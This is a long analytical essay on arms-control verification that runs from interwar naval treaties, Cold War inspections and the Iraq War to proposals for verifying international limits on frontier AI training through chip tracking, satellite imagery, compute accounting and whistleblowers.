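Suppose that every 5-point rise in detection also moves 1 from B to A in any conflict.

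| Detection with inspections | A's value from conflict | Detection needed to deter cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 14% | B would cheat |
| 20% | 15 | 22% | Both requirements fail |
| 30% | 17 | 29% | A would exploit B's openness |

More access makes cheating harder to hide, but it also raises the detection rate a deal needs. The deal must give A at least as much as it could get by attacking, which leaves less to reward B. With these figures, no level of access works. If the same inspections gave A only a third of the advantage, a detection rate of 20% would be enough and A's value from conflict would be 13, so a deal could hold.

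The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on what else inspectors would see. Inspectors would check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In their account, the deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

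### Missing information as a failure of commitment

A could promise B to use the inspectors' findings only to check for cheating. But once A knew where B was weak, it might gain by attacking, and nobody could make it keep the promise. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out, so A's inability to commit leaves it unable to tell whether B is arming.

Coe and Vaynman thus add a condition to Debs and Monteiro's theorem: hidden arming can lead to war only if the monitoring side cannot commit to not exploiting inspections. B's inability to commit to not arming still matters because it is why A needs monitoring.

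In the example, costly arming or conflict requires both an information problem and a commitment problem, so solving either one would be enough to prevent it. If A's satellites could detect 11% of attempts without B's help, the two sides could make a deal without inspections. If A could bind itself not to exploit inspections, B could allow them, and A would get the information it lacks. The commitment problem therefore helps cause the information problem. Better satellites would not make A's promises more credible.

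### Battleships between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship or submarine from some source before long. Spies might miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but the Admiralty thought they would notice large ones.

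The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription allowed a country to expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, since Allied supervisors had checked Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. American officials feared that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

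The American fear fits the model well. The British one fits less well, because ministers also worried about what France would learn. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown how little it could do. Britain wanted to hide this from France and did not fear a French attack, so its motive is closer to Fearon's private information with an incentive to misrepresent it. A French promise not to exploit the findings would not have made the British guarantee any more convincing.

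### The superpowers and their inspectors

The CIA recognised the trade-off in a 1951 estimate. It concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal its forces but would expose more American secrets. It judged that the Soviet Union would gain heavily on atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in the closed Soviet society.

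The Soviet Union usually refused inspections, though Coe and Vaynman doubt that it did so from habit or ideology. It accepted them in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, since inspectors in Antarctica would not threaten its military secrets. American analysts thought in 1963 that it mainly feared inspectors would find targets for an attack. The United States was more reluctant than its proposals suggested. It sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

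Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their forces at existing levels, with inspections to check. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want them either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 relied on satellites instead. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited what satellites could count. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the second attempt succeeded because satellites had improved.

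Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to changes in the missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Both explanations can be true, since counting silos requires satellites as well as silos. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, so Moscow might have refused it even if verification had been easy.

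Their best case for inspections is the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Crews could move these missiles at night on mobile launchers, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Officials later realised that this would give Soviet inspectors the same access in the United States. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because the inspectors could have demanded to visit the cereal factory.

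One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked similar. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could tell them apart by the size of their second stages, without anyone opening the canisters. Both sides accepted these more limited inspections, although the Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. As in the model, monitoring only had to be good enough to make cheating unattractive.

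By 1986 several Soviet agencies had also decided that earlier fears of inspections were exaggerated. That August, Politburo members discussed inspections of conventional forces. Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe, but the political leaders overruled him.

Coe and Vaynman present this as a reassessment of the trade-off, but it also suggests that some earlier refusals protected generals more than the country. They answer those who blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control by arguing that, if inspections were harmless, doves could simply accept as much monitoring as hawks demanded. This does not account for officials who oppose inspections because they fear embarrassment. A broader definition of the harm transparency does could include such fears, and Coe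 and Vaynman say that Vaynman used a more general one in *Enemies in Agreement*, her 2014 doctoral thesis on why only some agreements provide for verification. It is also hard to know whether Soviet leaders wanted a treaty because they judged inspections safe, or the reverse.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study, including the one involving Iraq, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows the scale of spending in these cases but doesn't measure how much of it the trade-off caused.

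### Weapons that look civilian

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Because almost any military technology has civilian uses, they compare technologies on two other features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If this is difficult, monitors need more access. The second is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, an inspector who looks at one application may learn about many others.

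They examine 24 technologies, some of which they count more than once because their features changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

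Nuclear technology shows why the two features matter separately. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so a treaty needs inspectors inside the plant. But nuclear plants are few and separate from other military activity, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's civilian nuclear programme, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw that inspections could give the Soviet Union less reason to attack by proving that West Germany was not building a bomb.

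In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s armed forces and many businesses relied on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American space shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about other American activities in space.

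Vaynman and Volpe place only five cases in the worst combination, which they call a "dead zone", so the evidence for the pattern is limited. Of these, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and its serious verification problems partly support their argument. Their classification also requires judgement, and some of these technologies might have escaped limits for other reasons. To avoid biasing the evidence in their favour, they left out general technologies such as electricity, which no state has had much reason to limit.

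They also expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone. Telling military systems from civilian ones would require access to their inner workings, and states would be reluctant to disclose their algorithms to rivals. For such technologies they suggest rules about what states do rather than what states possess, though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

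### Showing less, and wanting a deal

The scanner at the Soviet factory gate suggests that better tools can reduce the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on new technology and arms control, argues that the inspected state must be able to control what a tool collects and confirm that it collects nothing else. A fixed camera meets these requirements better than a human inspector, who can look around and remember what he sees. But the monitoring state may have to explain how its sensors work, which can reveal its own secrets.

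Drones do badly on the same test because they can change course to photograph something outside the agreement. Even piloted flights can cause suspicion. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory, and the United States left it in 2020 after critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to learn about American infrastructure. Satellites avoid this problem because they do not need the observed country's permission.

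Alternatively, a neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state has complied. This could remove the trade-off, but only if the inspected state believes that its rival cannot spy through the neutral body. Iraq, which obstructed UN inspectors, had reason to doubt that.

Safer inspections would not help two states that do not want an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers had not yet reached the point where technical questions about verification mattered. Their leaders did not see great harm in going without agreements. A government that seemed eager for one also had to worry that its rival would demand concessions in return, for example over Ukraine. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this bargaining cannot block a deal, because both sides know how much they would save and state A can make a final offer. Real governments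 may hide how much they want an agreement, which is again a problem of private information.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Both governments had once accepted its inspections, so the trade-off alone is unlikely to explain why it lapsed.

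## What the Iraq War and laboratory experiments show

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. It said its main aim was to end Iraq's pursuit of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Iraq had no such weapons and no active programmes to build them. Scholars have attributed this mistaken preventive war to the possibility of hidden arming, the danger that inspections posed to the Iraqi regime, the American habit of limited strikes, and misjudgement.

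Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had come very close to building a nuclear weapon, and had hidden the extent of its nuclear work from American intelligence. The ceasefire banned all of these weapons, and the United Nations sent inspectors to check. Iraq kept concealing parts of its programmes until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. The inspectors left in 1998, and the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days. Under growing pressure, Saddam agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return. Their findings were still ambiguous when the invasion began less than four months after they resumed work. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

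### Why Iraq and not North Korea

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the American government mainly wanted to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Such weapons would have made Saddam safe from any foreign attempt to remove him, while the Gulf War suggested that his army would be easy to defeat without them. They argue that Washington expected a preventive war to cost orders of magnitude less than deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam.

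In Debs and Monteiro's model, a war can be worth fighting on weak suspicion if its expected losses are small. If war would bring a loss of 4 and a nuclear Iraq a loss of 20, a suspicion of 20% is enough. They also cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which called for treating unlikely but catastrophic threats as if they were certain. In the model, attacking on a 1% suspicion makes sense only if the loss from war is no more than a hundredth of the loss it prevents.

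The attacks of 11 September 2001 help explain why the invasion came when it did. American leaders lost confidence that their intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. They also began to fear, on what Debs and Monteiro call flimsy intelligence, that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. The first change lowered Washington's estimate of the probability of detection, and the second raised the loss it expected if Iraq acquired nuclear weapons. Both changes make war more likely in the model, even if nothing in Iraq has changed.

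The United States tolerated North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, which led to a first bomb test in 2006, but invaded Iraq, which had no such programme. One reason is that North Korea could use its conventional forces to inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies, so a preventive war there would have done far more harm than one against Iraq. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would change less, because the United States had few military options against North Korea even before it had a bomb. If war would do 30 units of harm to the United States and the bomb only 10, attacking would be a mistake even for a government that was certain about the programme.

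The claim that war with North Korea would have been more destructive is the more convincing part of this comparison, since North Korea's conventional threat was plainly visible. The claim that a North Korean bomb would matter less is harder to check, because Debs and Monteiro made it already knowing which country the United States had attacked. The contrast also fits a simpler explanation, that a powerful state attacks enemies that cannot hit back.

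### Why Iraq did not prove that it had disarmed

According to Debs and Monteiro, Washington demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed, but it is hard to prove a negative. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every suspicious site in Iraq continuously, for much less than the cost of a war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group determined whether Iraq had disarmed at modest cost, even during an insurgency. However, the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Its success shows that inspectors with complete access could establish the facts, but it doesn't show that Saddam could have given them that access and stayed in power.

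Coe and Vaynman think Saddam could not safely have done so. The United States was secretly helping his opponents in Iraq try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could have learned how to get past his guards.

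The pattern of Iraqi obstruction fits this explanation. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. That pattern would also fit an Iraq that was hiding weapons, since the office that guarded Saddam was the one that hid them, and senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of guilt. Better evidence comes from captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had no reason to stage these meetings for Washington.

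The political scientist David Lake argues for a different motive in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). In his account, Saddam wanted Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority to remain unsure whether he had the weapons. Saddam could not send accurate signals to several audiences at once, so keeping them unsure made it impossible to reassure the United States. Coe and Vaynman think post-war investigators who reached similar conclusions mistook Saddam's motive.

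If a trustworthy neutral body had offered to search everything and publish only whether Iraq was complying, Saddam's response would have helped separate the two motives. He could have accepted if he feared a coup, since the inspectors would have kept everything else secret, but he would have refused if he was bluffing, because the published answer would have ended the bluff. Nobody made such an offer, so we don't know how he would have responded.

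Debs and Monteiro grant that Saddam may have been speaking to several audiences, but deny that this caused the war, because he had been doing so for more than a decade. The same objection could apply to his fear of a coup. But an unchanging motive can still explain why Washington remained uncertain, and the attacks of 2001 explain why it would no longer tolerate that uncertainty.

### Why Saddam took the risk

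Fear of inspections does not explain why Saddam risked an invasion by an army that had already crushed his in 1991. Schram suggests that he was also thinking about 1998, when the United States responded to Iraq turning inspectors away with a four-day bombing campaign, Operation Desert Fox. Saddam could have concluded that turning them away again would probably bring more bombing, though war remained possible.

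Some invented figures show how this could make defiance reasonable. Suppose full inspections would give Saddam's enemies a 20% chance of overthrowing him, bombing would leave him in power, and an invasion would certainly remove him. He is then safer refusing inspections if he thinks the chance of an invasion is below 20%. If the United States had been bad at limited strikes, he might have put that chance at 50% and let the inspectors in. In this account, the successful operation in 1998 weakened the threat meant to deter him later.

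Schram presents this as a possibility that depends on whether Desert Fox influenced Saddam. It also fits the years just after 1998 better than the last months before the war, when Washington's preparations made an invasion look much more likely. If Saddam had come to think an invasion was more likely, we would expect him to readmit inspectors, as he did in September 2002.

According to Debs and Monteiro, Saddam Hussein thought in the months before the invasion that Russia or France might oppose it, and that if they failed to stop it, Iraqi forces could kill enough Americans to turn the American public against the war. Both hopes depended on information hidden from him about how determined the United States was and how many casualties it would accept. Making Iraq's weapons programmes visible would not have corrected his view of either. He had some reason to discount the American threats he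 heard, because governments often exaggerate their resolve.

Lake doubts that this is enough. In his view, bargaining theory still cannot explain why Saddam did not give in at the last moment, when war was almost certain.

### Doubt or conviction in Washington

In an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Lake replied that Debs and Monteiro had turned a commitment problem into an information problem, and he asked where the uncertainty was in 2002 and 2003. Nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. A government that feels certain behaves as it would with full information, even when it is wrong.

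Debs and Monteiro replied that American officials were unsure whether Iraq was arming and doubted that they would detect a future attempt before it succeeded.

The intelligence record supports parts of both positions. According to Coe and Vaynman, American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. Iraq had been so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts. They were therefore guessing, as Debs and Monteiro maintain. But analysts who expect to find no evidence whether or not a programme exists will not change their minds when they find none, so a guess can become the conviction that Lake describes.

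The return of the inspectors offered a way to tell whether a government was unsure about Iraq's weapons or already convinced. Suppose a government begins with a 50% suspicion and thinks inspectors have a 50% chance each month of detecting an active programme. Three months without a discovery should lower its suspicion to 11%, and seven months to below 1%. After three months, a government that would attack only above 20% should have called off the invasion, while one that followed the one percent doctrine would have continued, as would one that was already certain Iraq had a programme.

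A government that had little faith in the inspectors would also have gone ahead with the invasion. If it thought they had only a 10% chance each month of detecting an existing programme, three months without a discovery would lower its estimate that Iraq had one only from 50% to 42%. The decision to invade before the inspectors had finished is therefore evidence against the view that American leaders had moderate doubts and trusted the inspections. It does not show whether they were convinced that Iraq had a programme, distrusted the inspectors, or would have fought over even a small risk.

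Lake's criticism of how Washington estimated the costs is harder to answer. The administration judged success by whether Saddam lost power and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Lake suspects this may have been deliberate, since a realistic estimate would have reduced public support. In the earlier example, if the true cost of war was 24 rather than 4, attacking was a mistake even if Iraq was certainly building a bomb that would cost the United States 20. This mistake has nothing to do with hidden arming, and Iraq could not have prevented it by making a credible promise.

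Debs and Monteiro take such estimates as given. They acknowledge that a theory of rational choice cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much. But they argue that the war did not require these misperceptions, because much of the American political system supported the invasion and people still debate whether Al Gore would have ordered it as president. Broad support does show that the decision did not depend on one man's psychology, but not that the reasoning was sound, since many supporters relied on the same intelligence and the same estimates of the war's cost.

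An article in Washington Monthly also objects that the theory does not clearly explain why the United States chose to occupy Iraq. If the aim was to stop a nuclear programme, a strike on a few facilities would have been cheaper. Hidden arming partly explains the choice. Bombers need to know where their targets are, so a government that believes weapons are well hidden can be sure of eliminating them only by taking control of the country. But eliminating weapons did not require turning Iraq into a democracy, which the article says was part of the plan from the beginning.

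### What proof would have changed

Even if inspectors had proved in early 2003 that Iraq had no active weapons programme, the United States would not have known what Iraq would do in 2006. Iraq still had the experts it needed to start again, and it planned to do so when sanctions ended. The inspections that Coe and Vaynman have in mind would therefore have had to be permanent, so that Iraq knew any later attempt would fail.

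If American leaders fought because they feared a secret programme, either such permanent inspections or a binding Iraqi promise not to arm would have prevented the war. If Coe and Vaynman are also right about why Saddam refused inspections, a binding American promise not to use them against him would have prevented it too. By this reasoning, the war required both a commitment problem on each side and the possibility that Iraq was arming in secret.

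Debs and Monteiro come close to this view. They attribute the war to Saddam's inability to commit to not seeking nuclear weapons and to the American fear of failing to detect an attempt. When a state chooses whether to arm, they see no need to choose between hidden information and commitment problems as explanations. Lake thinks his account and theirs agree more than they differ, including on the effects of September 2001 and the contrast with North Korea.

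They differ most over whether any deal was possible. Lake argues that the commitment problem was real but could not be solved, partly because the Bush administration believed that Saddam was uniquely evil. He thinks that by the autumn of 2002 the United States clearly intended to go to war, and he holds domestic interest groups partly responsible. If he is right, giving inspectors complete access might not have prevented the war.

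Iraq's obstruction, the timing of the invasion and the failure to find weapons are consistent with all of these accounts. Evidence that American leaders would have accepted permanent, unrestricted inspections instead of invading would support Coe and Vaynman's account. If the evidence showed that they wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found, it would support Lake's account and make Iraq a poor example of a war caused by imperfect verification.

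### Commitment problems in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun the 2002 crisis with an Iraq that could commit to keeping an agreement, but laboratory researchers can create a commitment problem for some bargainers and not for others. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned subjects to the conditions that produce one, to estimate its effect on how they bargain. In the historical record, states with commitment problems also differ from other states in many other ways, and random assignment deals with this difficulty.

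*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) uses an experiment to study how the length of a relationship affects bargaining. Two sides divide a resource, their bargaining strength changes, and they may have to bargain again. Tingley's model predicts that when strength is shifting, the two sides destroy more value the more likely they are to continue, because a longer future makes the commitment problem worse. Most earlier theory and experiments had stressed instead that people cooperate more when they are likely to meet again.

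In an invented game that follows the reasoning of Powell's model, two players divide $10 each round. If either player fights, the winner takes the whole pot from then on, but the pot shrinks to $8 a round. Player B would win a fight with probability 0.7 in the first round and 0.3 in any later round.

If there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, the game lasts two rounds on average. Fighting immediately is then worth $11.20 to B, while waiting is worth up to $14.40, so B has no reason to fight.

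If the chance of another round is 90%, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Fighting is then worth $56 to B, while waiting is worth at most $49.60, so B fights. The first payment can compensate B for one round of weakness but not for nine. An experimenter can change the chance of another round while holding everything else constant, which no one can do with two governments.

Such a game can test whether people foresee that a stronger partner will demand more, and whether they would rather fight now than face those demands later. This is relevant to states because Powell's explanation of preventive war assumes that leaders reason the same way. But the game's rules determine how strength changes, and both players know the change is coming, so it is more like a shift caused by economic growth than one caused by a secret weapons programme. To test Debs and Monteiro's theorem, researchers would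 have to let one player pay to become stronger and vary the chance that the other finds out.

Players in a game like this also know exactly what fighting will cost them, because the experimenter tells them. The American government had to estimate the cost of invading Iraq, and its estimate left out most of what came after the fall of Baghdad.

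## What can be verified about frontier AI training

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal settings through an enormous number of calculations. Training the most capable models, known as frontier models, takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. An agreement to limit such training would therefore probably limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. It could set a threshold for the number of calculations used to train a model, and either ban training above it or require permission.

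*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development. Four of them would ban training runs above a certain size, which ranges from 10²⁴ operations in the strictest proposal to 10²⁷, a thousand times as many, in the two loosest.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers trained their declared models as they claim, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is using hidden chips. Hidden chips become much harder to rule out as the agreement's compute threshold falls.

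### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Shavit proposed this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten think it would work today, because governments could halt production in the worst case.

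*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of nuclear material, and rates it highly as a tool for a treaty. But a registry that starts now would miss the chips already in use. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each.

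Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. Without cameras, a missing chip would go unnoticed for six weeks on average if inspectors counted every three months.

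Chips could also report their own location. A chip that replies quickly to a server must be near it, so reply times to several servers show roughly where the chip is without anyone entering the building. The method depends on a secret key that identifies each chip, and existing chips are probably not secure enough to protect it.

### Finding data centres

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

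| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Units like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

The equipment descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times are rough calculations that assume each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed.

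Whether satellites can catch a violation therefore depends as much on the compute threshold as on the satellites. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to exceed it. If the limit were 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 could exceed it in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Developers may also be able to split a training run across several sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

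The best available detection figures come from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four that drew less. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt detection limit depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They stress that the figures apply to sites nobody is trying to hide. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

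The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the program, and even a low rate would produce many false leads in a wide search. If analysts screened 100,000 buildings that contained no violation and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 1,000 false leads. Satellite images are therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving a violation.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw a large, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of them very large. A heavy load would usually belong to a legal business. Inspectors would also need the local electricity company's help, which a government hiding a site could block.

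### Checking what known chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know how its chips are being used. One approach is to account for every hour of chip time. The operator records all its work, inspectors check the record, and the operator shows that any unaccounted chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

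A lower limit on training compute requires a more complete record. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how the site used 95% of them, the remaining 5% is enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, on the same assumption about speed. At that rate, the unexplained computing would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two months and a limit of 10²⁵ in more than a year and a half.

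To check the records, inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results, an idea that also goes back to Shavit. If 5% of the entries in a long record were false, and repeating a false entry always exposed it, then repeating a random sample of 50 entries would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one. However, Scher and Thiergart point out that the work must take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they consider difficult to achieve.

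Sensors outside the chips could measure power, heat and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify training from power use alone if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead inspectors. They are more hopeful about limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips. Training one model across many groups requires moving a great deal of data between them, while answering a customer's question requires moving little. They think engineers could probably build such limits with minor changes to existing equipment.

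*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines these methods with continuous inspection of declared sites. As a precedent, it cites American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. These records would provide evidence of what declared chips had done, but the proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

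Security features inside the chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both these features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. They add that some existing chips may need replacing. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in less than two years. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for controlling known chips as unfinished. Inspectors could instead have chips switched off and check that they stay off, but this would also stop lawful work.

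### Inspectors, informants and spies

Methods that depend on people are closer to ready. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the United States has done with inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits that focus on the largest clusters and protect trade secrets. For suspected undeclared sites, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. No state has used this right, so it provides a legal precedent but no evidence that such inspections would work.

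Whistleblowers could reveal hidden sites as well as false records. Scher uses the American financial regulator's programme as a model. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each participant had a 0.2% chance of reporting the violation in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 people would have an 86% chance of exposure within a year, and a project with 100 would have an 18% chance. These chances would probably be lower if a government chose its staff for loyalty.

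Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other state's consent, but their findings are harder for third parties to check, and the agencies may not want to reveal how they obtained them.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Overlapping methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 88%. But if each also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%. Inspectors would therefore need to agree in advance how much evidence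 justifies an accusation.

### What a compute limit misses

Developers can also make models more capable by finding better algorithms, and much of this research needs little compute. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small. Research is easier to detect when it requires larger experiments, and some of the most important innovations do not show their full value in small ones.

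Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute limit. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over three years to keep preventing equally capable models. Inspectors would then have to find smaller sites, where satellite images and electricity records are least effective.

Governments could try to restrict the research itself. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant expertise, few enough for inspectors to focus on. If such research became a crime, he expects research effort to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Automation could undermine this approach, because AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. However, monitoring them raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

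Opinions differ on how much inspections would expose. Vaynman and Volpe, as described earlier, expected military AI to be both hard to distinguish from civilian AI and widely used, the worst combination for arms control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, would stand out from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. This could be true of a separate government project. The argument is less convincing if a company trains the model on the same clusters it uses to serve customers, because inspectors would then see both the training and the commercial work.

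### Three warnings from arms control

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, applies arms-control scholarship to this problem. It begins with the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

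Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs and let monitors observe them. It would warn each side of the other's progress but would not stop either from advancing. Even under this limited agreement, monitors might learn how quickly a country can bring chips into use, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading company organises its training. Daley's first warning is based on this risk, which is an example of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

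His second point is that technology that improves monitoring can also improve spying. Even records of when chips were in use could reveal a company's development schedule to an analyst who combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data that its rival has stored.

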